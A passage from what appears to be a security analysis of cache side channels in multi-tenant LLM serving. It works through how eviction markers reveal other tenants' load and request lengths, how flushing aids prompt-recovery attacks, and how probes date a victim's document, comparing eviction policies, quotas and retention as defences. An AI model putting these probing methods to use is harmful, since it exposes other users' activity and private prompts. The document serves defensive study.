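The eviction age is therefore between 390 and 400 seconds. The observer can use each marker for only one read, but a minute later most markers at these ages are unread, so the observer can repeat the measurement.

If $C$ is the number of blocks available to idle entries, $T$ the eviction age, and $m$ the number of blocks the observer writes per second, the others write about

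$$w = \frac{C}{T} - m$$

blocks per second. A marker of one block every 10 seconds makes $m$ negligible. If the eviction age falls from 400 to 200 seconds, $w$ rises from 100 to 200, so the other tenants are writing twice as much. The observer doesn't need to know the size of the pool to conclude this, because $C$ cancels out when comparing the two rates.

A one-block marker is too short for the observer to detect by timing whether it is still cached. If the service reports the number of cached tokens, the observer can use that instead. The provider has little reason to hide this number, since the entries belong to the observer and providers often charge less for cached tokens. Without such a report, the observer needs longer markers. At 2,000 tokens each, they add 12.5 blocks a second to the pool. The same fall from 400 to 200 seconds then means that other tenants' rate rose from 87.5 to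 187.5 blocks a second, slightly more than double.

When writing doubles, the eviction age falls gradually because the queue still holds blocks from the slower period. It drops by one second every second until it reaches 200 seconds. During this time, markers that the observer wrote 10 seconds apart disappear five seconds apart, so an observer who checks often enough can notice the change long before the eviction age settles. If all the other tenants stop writing, the markers almost stop disappearing.

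Random variation limits the precision. If each of the other tenants' requests adds 125 blocks, 320 requests fill the pool. With random arrivals, the filling time typically varies by about 22 seconds around its 400-second average. A doubling is easy to detect despite this variation, but a single extra request is not.

### What the eviction age reveals

The measurement shows the total amount of new text from all the other tenants, including the model's answers, which also fill blocks. The observer can learn from this when they are active, when their traffic grows, and perhaps when a large job runs each night. If only two companies share a server, all of this activity belongs to the other company. With hundreds of tenants, the observer would need outside knowledge to attribute it to a particular one.

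The markers move mainly in response to the amount of new text, not the number of requests. A request that repeats text from the last few minutes hardly affects them, because its blocks are already behind the older markers in the queue. A thousand users who share a long prompt within one account may therefore move the markers less than a few users with long documents of their own.

The eviction age can also fall because running requests take up more of the pool. If they suddenly hold half of it, the eviction age falls to 200 seconds even if nobody writes any faster. The observer knows that memory has become scarcer, but can't tell from the markers alone whether other tenants are writing more or running more requests at once.

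On a quiet server, the observer may be able to measure the length of a single request. Suppose they write a marker of 6,400 tokens, or 400 blocks, and then fill the rest of the pool with other text, so that the marker is next to be evicted. Another tenant sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens and receives an answer of 300. This request needs 144 blocks, which vLLM takes from the end of the marker. When the observer requests the marker again, the service reports 4,096 cached tokens instead of 6,400. The difference of 2,304 tokens gives the combined length of the prompt and answer to within about 16 tokens.

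Filling the pool takes about 45 seconds, like a flush in the Early Bird attack. The observer has to do this only once, because the next-oldest piece of filler can serve as the next marker. But the method measures only total length, so the observer can't separate two requests that arrive between checks, or tell a long prompt with a short answer from a short prompt with a long answer.

None of this reveals the wording of the victim's prompt. An observer with a short list of documents the victim might have sent could rule some out by length, but couldn't confirm the remaining one the way a direct probe could.

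Sun and Xiao's statement in *Where the Savings Go* that salting each account "leaks nothing" is consistent with this, because their definition of security covers what a tenant sends but not how much. It compares a victim who sends a particular text with one who sends an equally long text at the same time, and both write the same number of blocks. Sun and Xiao list the eviction of a tenant's own blocks among the effects that a tenant can observe, but they didn't measure it.

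### Evidence from delays

The calculations above follow from vLLM's documented eviction order, not from an attack on a running server. Sun and Xiao compare their own attack with seven others, and none of the eight relies on eviction alone. The attacks observe response times, the delay between tokens or the order of answers. PromptPeek also checks whether its own entries have been evicted, but only to decide whether to continue recovering a prompt.

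The nearest evidence comes from Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, who estimated how much cache memory a server was using from the delay between the tokens of an answer. For each new token, the GPU has to read the stored keys and values of every running request. The more of them there are, the longer each step takes for everyone. If $F$ is the amount of cache data that running requests use and $B$ is the speed of the GPU's memory, the time between tokens is roughly

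$$t = a\,\frac{F}{B} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and server.

The tests of this relationship used more than 900,000 pairs of measurements. $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.649 with one request running at a time, 0.848 with two, 0.958 with four and 0.980 with sixteen. The single-request test did not measure other tenants' activity, because the only load was the user's own. With two or more requests, the delay closely followed their total memory use. Memory use never exceeded about 9% of the pool, and most of the correlation came from large differences in use, so the delay is better at separating a busy server from an idle one than at showing small changes.

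Wang and colleagues then trained a program to sort the memory use into ten levels from a series of delays. It chose the right level 87% of the time on their own server. With an industry partner, they also observed, but did not attack, a production service that ran a much larger model. A program trained for that service was right 77% of the time when all requests went to one copy of the model and, without retraining, 68% of the time when requests alternated between two copies. Delays therefore still indicated memory use under real traffic, though training required data on the server's actual memory use. An outside attacker would have to rent similar hardware and collect that data there.

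This supports the idea that one tenant can measure another's load, but the delay and the eviction age measure different things. The delay reflects only the requests running at that moment, because idle entries don't slow the next token. The eviction age reflects what tenants have written over several minutes, including requests that finished long ago. An observer with both measurements could separate the two causes of a shorter eviction age, since a rise in running requests would also increase the delay. If the provider releases each answer in one piece, the observer can no longer measure the delay between tokens but can still use the markers to measure the eviction age.

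### Tests on commercial services

Other tenants' load was much harder to detect on three large services. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao reported in *Isonomy* on tests of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs. They measured load visibility, which is how well one client can detect a service's work for another. In each trial, they sent one request with either 64 tokens of random text or a long prompt of about 98,000 tokens or more, followed within milliseconds by sixteen short requests. They then tried to tell from a short request's time to first token (TTFT) whether the first prompt had been long.

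| Service | Advantage from the first request's own delay | Advantage from a later request's delay | 95% upper bound for the later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The first column of numbers shows that the long prompt took noticeably longer. The short requests showed only measurement noise, including those that Sun and Xiao sent from other workspaces, projects or organisations. But on their own vLLM server, requests queued behind a probe revealed a cache hit almost every time.

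The result may partly reflect where the requests ran. Each provider chooses which of its many machines handles a request, so Sun and Xiao couldn't ensure that a short request ran on the same machine as the long one. They tried to make this more likely by giving all the requests in a trial the same cached opening, since services often send such requests to a machine that already holds it. Of the three providers, only OpenAI documents that it does this. The short requests still showed no detectable effect at OpenAI, but with 196 trials the upper bound was 0.129, so the test could have missed a small effect.

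An ordinary attacker faces the same obstacle, so the tests are good evidence that clients of these services can't easily detect each other's work from response times. The tests don't show whether clients could detect it from evictions, because Sun and Xiao used fresh text for every trial and never checked whether older entries had disappeared.

A long prompt could affect evictions without delaying other requests. In the example pool, 98,304 tokens fill 6,144 blocks, or 15% of the space. At 100 blocks a second, the pool would evict older markers about 61 seconds earlier, nearly three times the typical random variation. The effect would also last for minutes, whereas a short request would show a delay only if it arrived while the machine was busy. OpenAI cached the long prompts in these trials, so they occupied cache space somewhere.

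Whether other tenants' activity would evict a marker on such a service depends on how much memory its machines have and how they remove old entries. According to Sun and Xiao, providers say they keep entries for about five minutes to 24 hours. If a provider deletes every entry after a fixed time and always has enough memory until then, markers reveal only that time. Separate memory quotas for each tenant would also block the measurement, because one tenant's writes could not evict another's markers. If entries from many tenants compete for the same memory, as in vLLM's default design, the markers would reflect the combined activity of everyone on the machine that holds them.

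## Random replacement in place of LRU

If a server evicts entries at random instead of using LRU, an observer can no longer infer from the loss of one entry that less recently used ones are gone. PromptPeek's attacker, for example, could find that a wrong guess had been evicted while the victim's prompt was still in the cache. Hits also no longer affect which entry the server evicts next, which closes the LRU channel that Xiong and Szefer found in processors. But an observer can still detect hits and count evicted markers.

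### How long an entry survives

Suppose a cache holds $N$ entries and each eviction removes one of them, with equal probability. The chance that a particular entry survives $k$ evictions is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k \approx e^{-k/N}.$$

On the travel assistant's server, with 40,000 blocks and 100 evictions a second, an entry survives for 400 seconds on average. This equals the eviction age under LRU, but individual entries may last much longer or be evicted almost immediately.

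| Time since anyone used the entry | Chance it is still cached, LRU | Chance it is still cached, random |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 86% |
| 200 seconds | 100% | 61% |
| 390 seconds | 100% | 38% |
| 410 seconds | 0% | 36% |
| 1,200 seconds | 0% | 5% |

A marker therefore reveals much less. Take a cache of 1,000 entries and an observer who wants to know whether it has made 900 or 1,100 evictions since a certain moment. Under LRU, one marker written at that moment is enough, because it disappears at the 1,000th eviction. Under random eviction, the marker survives with probability $p_1 = 0.406$ after 900 evictions and $p_2 = 0.333$ after 1,100, so the observer has to count the survivors among many markers. For a 5% chance of error either way, the number of independent markers needed is about

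$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)}{p_1 - p_2}\right)^2 \approx 460.$$

Random eviction hides small changes in load, but a patient observer can still detect large ones. If the other tenants on the travel assistant's server start writing twice as fast, the share of markers that survive 400 seconds falls from 37% to 14%, and the observer can detect the change with about 34 markers. The observer can also read a marker repeatedly, because a hit no longer renews it.

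### What a hit still proves

Where tenants can reuse each other's entries, a hit on a text that B has never sent still proves that someone else sent it, but the timing becomes uncertain. If someone used the text once, at an unknown time, a hit leaves a 37% chance that the use was more than 400 seconds ago and a 5% chance that it was more than 20 minutes ago. A miss is also weaker evidence that nobody used the text recently, since a text used a minute ago is already gone in 14% of cases.

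B can still estimate how often people use a text. If uses arrive at random at an average rate $r$, the text is missing for $1/r$ seconds on average until someone sends it. It then stays for $T$ seconds on average, however many hits it gets. The share of time it spends in the cache, and so the probability that a probe hits, is

$$p = \frac{T}{T + 1/r} = \frac{rT}{1 + rT}.$$

The next table compares this with the LRU formula, again with $T$ at 400 seconds.

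| Average time between uses | Probes that hit, LRU | Probes that hit, random |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 seconds | 10% | 9.5% |
| 577 seconds | 50% | 41% |
| 249 seconds | 80% | 62% |
| 60 seconds | 99.9% | 87% |
| 6 seconds | 100% | 98.5% |

Random eviction reveals almost the same amount as LRU about rarely used texts, but more about popular ones. Under LRU, B couldn't tell whether a text was used once a minute or ten times a minute. Random eviction sometimes drops even a popular text, so about 40 probes a few minutes apart would be enough for B to distinguish the two rates.

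Probing a rarely used text takes longer, because B's own copy has no fixed expiry. B has to wait 31 minutes, instead of 400 seconds, to be 99% sure that the copy is gone.

### Flushing the cache

Under LRU, the Early Bird attacker cleared every idle entry by writing one pool's worth of new text. Under random eviction, 37% of the old entries remain after the same amount of writing. To remove a particular entry with 99% certainty, the attacker must write 4.6 times the pool's capacity. Using the earlier figures, this raises the time per flush from about 45 seconds to three and a half minutes, and the price from $0.32 to $1.47.

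The attacker can save money by accepting incomplete flushes. After one pass over the pool, a correct guess always hits because the application has just restored the system prompt, while a wrong guess hits 37% of the time because the attacker's own old copy is still cached. This shrinks the average difference between right and wrong guesses to 63% of its former size, so the attacker needs about 2.5 times as many readings ($1/0.63^2$). The attack still works, but a guess that took ten readings and seven and a half minutes would then take 25 readings and 19 minutes.

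### Random replacement in processors

Processor designers have studied random eviction for much longer. Xiong and Szefer proposed it as a defence against their own attack and simulated its effect on performance using a standard set of test programs. When they replaced pseudo-LRU in the first-level data cache with random eviction or FIFO, misses rose slightly overall, though they fell for some programs. Average cycles per instruction changed by less than 2%. They note that most ARM processors already use a pseudo-random rule because it is simple.

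Random eviction within a small set doesn't stop Prime+Probe, because a victim's miss still evicts something from that set. Later designs therefore also randomised where lines go. *CEASER* (Qureshi, 2018) encrypted each address before using it to choose a set, so that attackers couldn't easily tell which lines compete for the same set. It also changed the key gradually, moving one line for every 100 accesses, and programs ran about 1% slower. Qureshi calculated that this would withstand more than 100 years of attack. *New Attacks and Defense for Encrypted-Address Cache* (Qureshi, 2019) then presented two much stronger attacks and a revised defence.

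*Scattercache* (Werner, Unterluggauer and colleagues, 2019) gives each way of the cache its own mapping, which differs between security domains, such as separate users. Werner and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to observe at least 33.5 million of the victim's memory accesses to find a reliable group of competing lines. *MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2020) reports that a later attack found less reliable groups within 140,000 accesses.

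Saileshwar and Qureshi's own design, also called Mirage but unrelated to Yan and Zhang's defence for LLM servers, drops the small sets. On a miss, it evicts a line chosen at random from the whole cache, so an attacker can't learn anything about the new line's address from which line was evicted. Hits don't affect later evictions, so the design also defeats Reload+Refresh. In simulations, the cache had 2.4% more misses than one with LRU, and programs ran 2% slower. It needed 17% to 20% more storage, mainly so that the processor could find a line quickly wherever it was. A KV cache in vLLM wouldn't need this extra storage for lookups, because vLLM can already find any block in the pool by its key.

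These designs mostly address attacks in which programs compete for space. Liu and Lee (2014), in *Random Fill Cache Architecture*, distinguish those from reuse attacks such as Flush+Reload. Random eviction can't prevent reuse attacks, because they exploit the reuse of cached data, which is the purpose of a cache. Liu and Lee instead change what enters the cache. On a miss, the processor passes the requested data to the program without caching it and caches a random neighbouring line. Xiong and Szefer point out that hits would still update the LRU state, so their LRU channel could survive this change. Random fill also has no obvious counterpart in a KV cache, where a server would have to compute a "neighbouring" prompt that nobody had sent.

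### Occupancy attacks

Even with MIRAGE, an attacker who fills much of the cache can count how many of their lines are evicted to estimate how much memory a victim has used. Saileshwar and Qureshi acknowledge this and cite earlier work that used such counts to recognise which website a victim was visiting. They know of no effective remedy except dividing the cache into fixed parts. Tenants with separate salts can likewise estimate each other's cache use by counting their own evicted entries.

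Researchers dispute how much such an attack can reveal. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (2023) tested five designs and reported the first recovery of a full AES key from a randomised cache by this method. Cao and Saileshwar (2025), in *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*, traced the result for MIRAGE to an error in the simulation. The simulation seeded its random number generator with 42 before every encryption, so the "random" evictions followed the same sequence each time. With a new seed for each run, the attacker's timings varied by about 100,000 cycles, far more than the few thousand cycles by which the victim's accesses had changed them. The attack could then no longer recover the key, even after thousands of encryptions.

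Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025), the original team, replied in *Addendum* with a statistical test of the corrected design. The timings for two different keys still differed by far more than chance would explain ($p \approx 10^{-12}$). This shows that some information leaks, but not that an attacker could recover a key from it, which the team left to later work. Both sides accept that occupancy leaks in principle. The practical lesson for LLM servers is that an attacker must not be able to predict or reset the random choices.

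### Why random eviction breaks prefix chains

Random eviction makes holes in prefix chains, and a KV cache can normally use only the blocks before the first hole. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 blocks, and the server makes 1,000 random evictions after a tenant has stored a prefix of 64 blocks. Each block survives with probability 0.905, so the whole prefix survives with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{64 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.002.$$

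On average, about 58 of the 64 blocks are still in memory, but only nine or ten come before the first missing block. The other 48 or so take up space but can't be used.

This affects conversations most. Liu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *When Fancy Eviction Fails*, analysed traffic from two public LLM services. At one of them, the median gap between two requests in the same session was 8.2 seconds, and the median request in a multi-turn session was 66,605 tokens long. LRU would almost always keep such a prompt until the next turn. On the travel assistant's server, 8.2 seconds of random evictions would remove only 2% of the blocks, but the first missing block would come after about 48 blocks on average. The server could reuse roughly 770 tokens and would have to reprocess the other 65,000 or more.

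The holes also confuse an observer, because a long text with missing blocks saves much less time. The tenants who own the text lose the same saving, so random eviction of single blocks protects them mostly by making the cache less useful.

A server can recover some of the loss by recomputing only the missing blocks and reusing those after them. Liu and colleagues tried this on a modified vLLM with a policy called RandomCompute, which samples blocks at random and evicts the one with the lowest ratio of recomputation work to time since last use. RandomCompute left an average of 9.21 holes per request in their simulations, and its average TTFT on the real server was four times that of LRU. When they evicted runs of neighbouring blocks instead, the number of holes fell by a factor of 8.7 and the average TTFT was 19.9% shorter than under LRU, but the median request was slower, at 171 milliseconds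 compared with 112.

### Evicting leaves or whole prompts

The server can avoid holes by evicting at random from among the last blocks of idle prompts, which are the leaves in SGLang's tree. Each prompt then shrinks from its end, and what remains is usable. But the amount missing shows roughly how long ago someone last used the text.

Suppose again that the pool holds 10,000 blocks, and that every prompt is 64 blocks long and used once. Cached prompts range from complete to almost gone and have about 32 blocks left on average, so the pool holds about 312 of them. Each loses one block per 312 evictions on average. If B sends a text of 64 blocks and finds the last 16 missing, the server has made about 5,000 evictions since someone last sent the whole text. At 25 evictions a second, that was about 200 seconds ago, give or take 50. B could not make this estimate if the server evicted single entries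 at random.

Markers also become more informative because each one gives a number instead of a yes or no. B needs about nine 64-block markers to distinguish 9,000 evictions from 11,000 in this pool. With random eviction of single blocks, B would need about 460 one-block markers, which is a similar amount of text but many more requests.

Evicting whole prompts at random removes this clue. After 1,000 block evictions, or about 16 prompts out of 156, a given prompt is still complete with probability 0.90 and otherwise entirely gone. This policy is closest to the simple single-entry model, and the calculations for hits and flushes apply to it with few changes.

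However, coarse eviction wastes space in a small cache. Liu and colleagues found that evicting entire sessions instead of blocks under LRU lowered the hit rate by 10.5 percentage points with a 24-gigabyte cache and by 3.3 points with 48 gigabytes. The difference almost disappeared in pools of main memory or disk. A few very long sessions cause most of the loss in hit rate, since the largest 1% held 20.3% of all the cached data. When evicting a session, the server would also have to keep any opening that other prompts share, such as a system prompt. At the service with the long sessions, system prompts made up only 4.7% of the distinct blocks but 18.4% of all accesses.

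Evicting a whole prompt also causes a delay for the tenant who returns to it. *RR-Evict* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem under LRU for AI agents, which call a model many times and build up a long history. Each call marks the agent's entire history as recently used at once, so LRU later evicts the histories of a few agents almost completely, and those agents face a long delay when they resume. RR-Evict instead spreads evictions across all idle agents. This may improve performance, but it would probably make the missing part of a marker an even steadier measure of how much the server has evicted.

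### Random policies built for KV caches

Researchers have built and measured two eviction policies with a random element on LLM servers, both to improve speed. One is RandomCompute. *Randomization Boosts KV Caching, Learning Balances Query Load* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) describes the other, Randomized Leaf Token eviction (RLT), which was built for SGLang. RLT marks every token that a request uses and evicts a random unmarked leaf. Once requests have used more distinct tokens than the cache can hold, the server clears the marks and starts a new phase.

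A server may get more cache hits under random eviction than under LRU if requests arrive in an order unfavourable to LRU. In one test, requests came in turn from 64 groups, each with its own shared prefix. LRU tended to evict a group's prefix shortly before its next turn, so only 6.1% of tokens hit the cache, compared with 41.9% under RLT. When requests arrived in random order at four servers, the difference was much smaller, at 23.9% for LRU and 26.4% for RLT. The average time spent on evictions rose from 0.13 to 0.71 milliseconds, which is negligible for most requests.

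RLT would give only partial privacy, because the marks record recent use. A hit protects an entry for the rest of the phase, so hits still affect evictions. An entry that nobody uses during a whole phase is evicted by the end of it. If a phase lasts 400 seconds, a hit therefore proves that someone used the text within the last 800 seconds. An attacker can also flush the cache with certainty by writing at most twice its capacity. RandomCompute is also more likely to evict blocks that have been idle for a long time, and its choice becomes more predictable as it samples more blocks.

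Neither team measured what an observer could learn, and no one appears to have published a random eviction policy designed to protect privacy in a KV cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists the usual defences as isolating users, limiting request rates and hiding differences in timing, but does not include changing the eviction policy.

### First in, first out

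FIFO's eviction order doesn't depend on hits, so an observer can't infer them from it. But FIFO keeps the sharp cut-off that random eviction removes. With FIFO, the travel assistant's server evicts every idle entry 400 seconds after storing it.

This lets B date a text more precisely than under LRU. Suppose B's first probe hits. The probe doesn't renew the entry, so B can keep probing every second until the text disappears. If that happens at 12:05:10, the server stored the text 400 seconds earlier, at 11:58:30. B doesn't learn when anyone used the text after it was stored. B also can no longer conclude from a miss that nobody has used the text in the last 400 seconds, since the server may have evicted it just after a hit.

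Markers work better for the same reason, since B can check one every second and see exactly when it disappears. Flushing is also more reliable, because one pass over the pool removes every idle entry, including those that other tenants keep using. The average hit probability is again $rT/(1+rT)$, so popular texts lose as many hits under FIFO as under random eviction, while the observer gets much better timing.

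### Least frequently used

A policy that evicts the entries with the fewest hits, like SGLang's `lfu`, keeps popular texts and quickly evicts one-off texts. If 35,000 of the travel assistant's 40,000 blocks hold prompts with several hits each, new texts share the other 5,000. At 100 new blocks a second, a text that nobody repeats lasts only 50 seconds. B has less time to find it, but can infer from a hit that it was used within the last 50 seconds instead of the last 400. B also needs to write only 5,000 blocks to flush such a text.

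Popular texts stay much longer. A long conversation can collect dozens of hits on its early blocks, and those blocks may remain after the conversation ends. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (2026) describes this as a performance problem, because the server keeps data from finished sessions and evicts useful data from active ones. It also affects privacy, since B might still detect a conversation from hours ago, though without learning when it took place. B's own probes add to the hit count and help keep the text in the cache.

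B can also learn how popular other tenants' prompts are by writing several markers and giving each a different number of hits. If markers with up to three hits disappear and those with four remain, the server is evicting entries with about three hits.

Operators have little performance reason to accept these leaks. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, frequency-based policies had much lower hit rates than LRU on both services' traffic. The number of past hits mostly reflected how long a session had lasted and poorly predicted when its next request would come.

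## Separate quotas and fixed retention times

Under all the eviction rules described so far, tenants compete for the same memory, so one tenant's new text pushes out another's entries. A server can prevent this by giving each tenant a fixed quota of memory. It can also keep every entry for a fixed time, if it has enough memory to hold them all until they expire.

### How a quota separates evictions

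Suppose the travel assistant's server divides its 40,000 blocks equally among four tenants. Each tenant has 10,000 blocks and its own LRU list, and a cache salt stops it from hitting the others' entries. The server handles a tenant's request in three steps:

1. It looks for the start of the prompt among the tenant's own entries.
2. It moves any blocks that hit to the most recently used end of the tenant's list.
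3. If the quota is full, it makes room by evicting blocks from the other end of the same list.

The list after a request therefore depends only on the request and the list before it. If a tenant starts from the same list on two days and sends the same series of requests, the server evicts the same entries in the same order, even if the other tenants are idle one day and busy the other. An observer who writes one block every 10 seconds keeps each marker for 100,000 seconds, or almost 28 hours, whatever the other tenants do.

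The argument holds only if the quota also covers running requests, because vLLM allocates their memory from the same pool. The order of the list must also not depend on other tenants. vLLM ranks blocks by when a request ends, and if a tenant has two requests running at once, other tenants' load might change which one ends first. Ranking blocks by when the request arrived would avoid this.

Quotas affect only evictions. A busy server still takes longer between tokens, and people who share an account still share one list.

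### Why the replacement records must be separate too

Some processors already divide their caches between programs. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology assigns each program ways of the last-level cache, and a program's misses can evict only lines in its own ways. Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues (2018) point out in *DAWG* that programs can still affect each other's evictions through the bits that record which lines were used recently.

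They illustrate this with a four-way set that uses tree-based pseudo-LRU. The receiver owns three ways, which hold lines A, B and C, and the sender owns the fourth, which holds X. One bit in the tree points to the half of the set that was used less recently, either A and B or C and X. The receiver reads A and then B, so the bit points to C and X. If the sender now reads X, the bit points back to A and B. The receiver then reads a new line, D. If the sender read X, D replaces A. Otherwise D replaces C, the only line in the other half that the receiver may evict. The receiver can then time a read of A to learn whether the sender used X, even though the sender never took any of the receiver's cache space.

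DAWG, Kiriansky and colleagues' design, also separates the records. A program can hit only in its own ways, evict only from them, and change only their record bits. The choice of what to evict for one program must not depend on what any other program has read. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, a 2026 paper on cache isolation, still treats DAWG as the standard example of strict partitioning.

A KV cache with exact LRU would be safe even with one common queue, as long as the server considered only a tenant's own blocks when evicting for that tenant, because other tenants' entries don't change the order among those blocks. More complicated policies could have the same flaw as the processor. RLT, the random policy built for SGLang, protects recently used tokens with marks that it clears from time to time. If tenants had separate quotas but the server cleared everyone's marks at once, the busiest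 tenants' activity would determine when other tenants' entries lost their protection.

### What isolation by user costs

In 2024, Pang, Wang and Liao proposed dividing the KV cache by user in *Cache Partitioning for Mitigating Timing Side-Channel Attacks in LLM Serving Systems*. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* describes their design as giving each user a separate radix tree. According to Sun and Xiao, Pang, Wang and Liao tested it by sending six groups of prompts as a new user and recording the TTFT. This test shows whether one user can hit another's entries, but it provides little evidence about evictions. A server could give every user a separate tree and still evict the least recently used leaf across all the trees, so one user's load would still affect another's entries.

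The team behind *Selective KV-Cache Sharing* measured how much TTFT rises when each user has a separate tree, compared with one cache for everyone.

| Model and test | Increase in TTFT |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, prompts that overlap between users | 2.3% to 8.9% |
| Llama-2-70B, the same kind of prompts | 8.3% to 38.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, conversations of several turns | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, conversations of several turns | 118% |

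Isolation reduces performance more for larger models because they take longer to process a prompt again. The performance loss also depends on how much of the reuse is between users. In one of the team's collections of conversations, the reuse rate was 7% within users and 25% between them. In another, it was 31% within users and only 9% between them, so isolation would lose much less reuse. At Alibaba, where hits between users were extremely rare, it would lose almost none. In Sun and Xiao's tests, isolation by account kept 80% to 95% of the throughput, which also suggests that the performance loss is moderate when most reuse happens within an account.

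These figures mainly reflect the loss of shared entries. Fixed quotas also use memory inefficiently, because some tenants need more than their share and others need less.

### Idle capacity

Suppose one of the four tenants, A, writes 70 blocks a second and the other three write 10 each. The total is still 100.

| | Eviction age in a common pool | Eviction age with quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | 400 seconds | 143 seconds |
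| Each of the others | 400 seconds | 1,000 seconds |

At the chat service that Chen and colleagues studied, about half of the hits within conversations came one to five minutes after the previous use. If its reuse followed a similar pattern, tenant A would lose a large share of its hits. The other three tenants would gain less, because most people who return to a conversation come back well before 400 seconds have passed.

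Quotas also become impractical when there are many tenants. With 200 tenants, each would get 200 blocks, or 3,200 tokens. A single prompt of 66,000 tokens, typical of the long sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, would need more than 20 quotas. Processor caches reach their limit with far fewer tenants. *Timing Cache Accesses to Eliminate Side Channels in Shared Software* (2020) notes that DAWG supports at most 16 domains at a time, and puts its performance overhead at 4% to 12% because each program has less cache.

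### Lending idle capacity brings the signal back

An operator will want to lend out memory that a tenant isn't using. Suppose tenant D has no traffic overnight and its 10,000 blocks are empty. The server lends them to A, whose eviction age rises from 143 to 286 seconds.

At 9:00, D starts to write 50 blocks a second, and the server takes back one of A's blocks for each block that D needs. A now loses 120 blocks a second instead of 70, so its oldest markers disappear faster. After 200 seconds, D has its whole quota back and A's eviction age is 143 seconds again. A can tell from its markers when D started writing and roughly how fast. If D is the only tenant with memory to lend, A knows that the writes are D's, whereas in a common pool A would see only the total for all tenants.

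D learns nothing about A from its own evictions if the server lends out only D's empty blocks and returns them as soon as D needs them. If the server also lent out blocks holding D's idle entries, D would later find those entries missing and could conclude that another tenant had needed the space.

Designers of secure processors have been cautious about adjusting cache shares to demand. DAWG can move ways from one program to another, but it empties each way first and resets its record bits. Kiriansky and colleagues consider fixed shares too wasteful but leave how to choose the sizes securely to future work. *MI6* (2018), a processor design for programs that must be isolated even from the operating system, doesn't adapt a protected program's share of the cache to demand. The aim is to prevent attacks that measure how much cache others occupy.

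An LLM server could compromise by changing quotas only at set times. If it chooses one of eight sizes for a tenant's quota every hour, the tenant's evictions can reveal at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits an hour about everyone else. The server could also use idle memory for the provider's own jobs, whose evictions no tenant can observe.

### Fixed retention and what providers promise

With fixed retention, the server removes an entry when a timer runs out. The timer can start when the server creates the entry, or restart each time someone uses it. Either way, entries disappear at the same age however busy the server is, so markers reveal only the length of the timer.

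Commercial services describe how long their caches keep entries, but few promise an exact lifetime. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it said it usually cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour. The next table gives more recent terms from OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Microsoft's *Prompt caching* and DeepInfra's *Prompt cache retention*.

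| Provider | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours at twice the price for writing it |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes after the last use, or one hour at a higher price |
| Microsoft (Azure) | usually 5 to 10 minutes without use and at most one hour, with a longer option |
| DeepInfra | no guarantee by default, or a guaranteed 5 minutes or one hour for an extra charge |

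A minimum lifetime protects other tenants' privacy only until it ends. If a provider guarantees 30 minutes and then keeps an entry until it needs the memory, whether a marker survives past 30 minutes shows how scarce memory is, just as it would under LRU. A stated lifetime of "usually 5 to 10 minutes" can leak the same information. To hide its load, the server would have to delete each entry when its timer ran out, even with plenty of free memory.

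TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, offers a weaker form of retention. An application can give part of a prompt a priority from 0 to 100 and set how long that priority lasts before returning to the default. The server evicts low-priority blocks first, so a high-priority entry is likely to stay cached. But when memory runs short, which entries stay still depends on what other tenants have cached.

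### How much memory is enough

If tenants write $w$ blocks a second, nobody reuses them, and each stays for $R$ seconds, the server needs room for $wR$ idle blocks. At 100 blocks a second, a five-minute lifetime takes up 30,000 of the travel assistant's 40,000 blocks. A one-hour lifetime would need 360,000 blocks. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 330 gigabytes, several times the memory of an A100 but feasible in a server's main memory. A 24-hour lifetime would need about eight terabytes, which would require disks.

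With a five-minute lifetime, the pool fills up if tenants write more than 133 blocks a second. The server then has to evict entries early or stop caching new ones, and an observer who writes markers can detect either response. Below that rate, the observer can't learn anything about load from the markers.

An attacker can also cause the shortage. When the other tenants write 100 blocks a second, the attacker needs to write only 34 more per second, or about 540 tokens, to push the total over the limit. Addagada's GPU could process 14,000 uncached tokens per second. To guarantee retention times, the server therefore needs a quota on how much each tenant can write. If it limits each of four tenants to 33 blocks a second, their entries always fit, and no tenant can shorten another's retention.

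Fixed retention with enough memory also slows the Early Bird attack. With a five-minute timer, the attacker's flood of new text evicts nothing, so they must wait for their old guesses to expire. Even if they test all their guesses for a token in each round, ten rounds for that token take 50 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes when they could flush the example pool. With a one-hour timer, the same ten rounds would take ten hours.

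### Dating a text by its timer

When users can hit each other's cache entries, as when a gateway sends all their requests through one account, fixed retention gives B more precise timing than LRU does. Under LRU, B has to estimate the eviction age, which varies by about 22 seconds even under a steady load. A fixed retention time is often public and doesn't change with load.

Suppose entries last exactly 300 seconds from their last use. If a probe hits at 12:00, someone used the text after 11:55. If a victim has sent a 6,000-token document once, B can again probe for it in growing steps, so that no probe restarts the timer for the tokens still to be tested:

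| Time | B sends | Result for the new tokens | B concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | the first 2,000 tokens | hit | the victim sent it after 11:55 |
| 12:01 | the first 4,000 tokens | hit | after 11:56 |
| 12:02 | the whole document | miss | before 11:57 |

B now knows to within a minute when the victim sent the document. At Anthropic, the timer starts when a request begins, however long the answer takes, so B would learn the request's start time.

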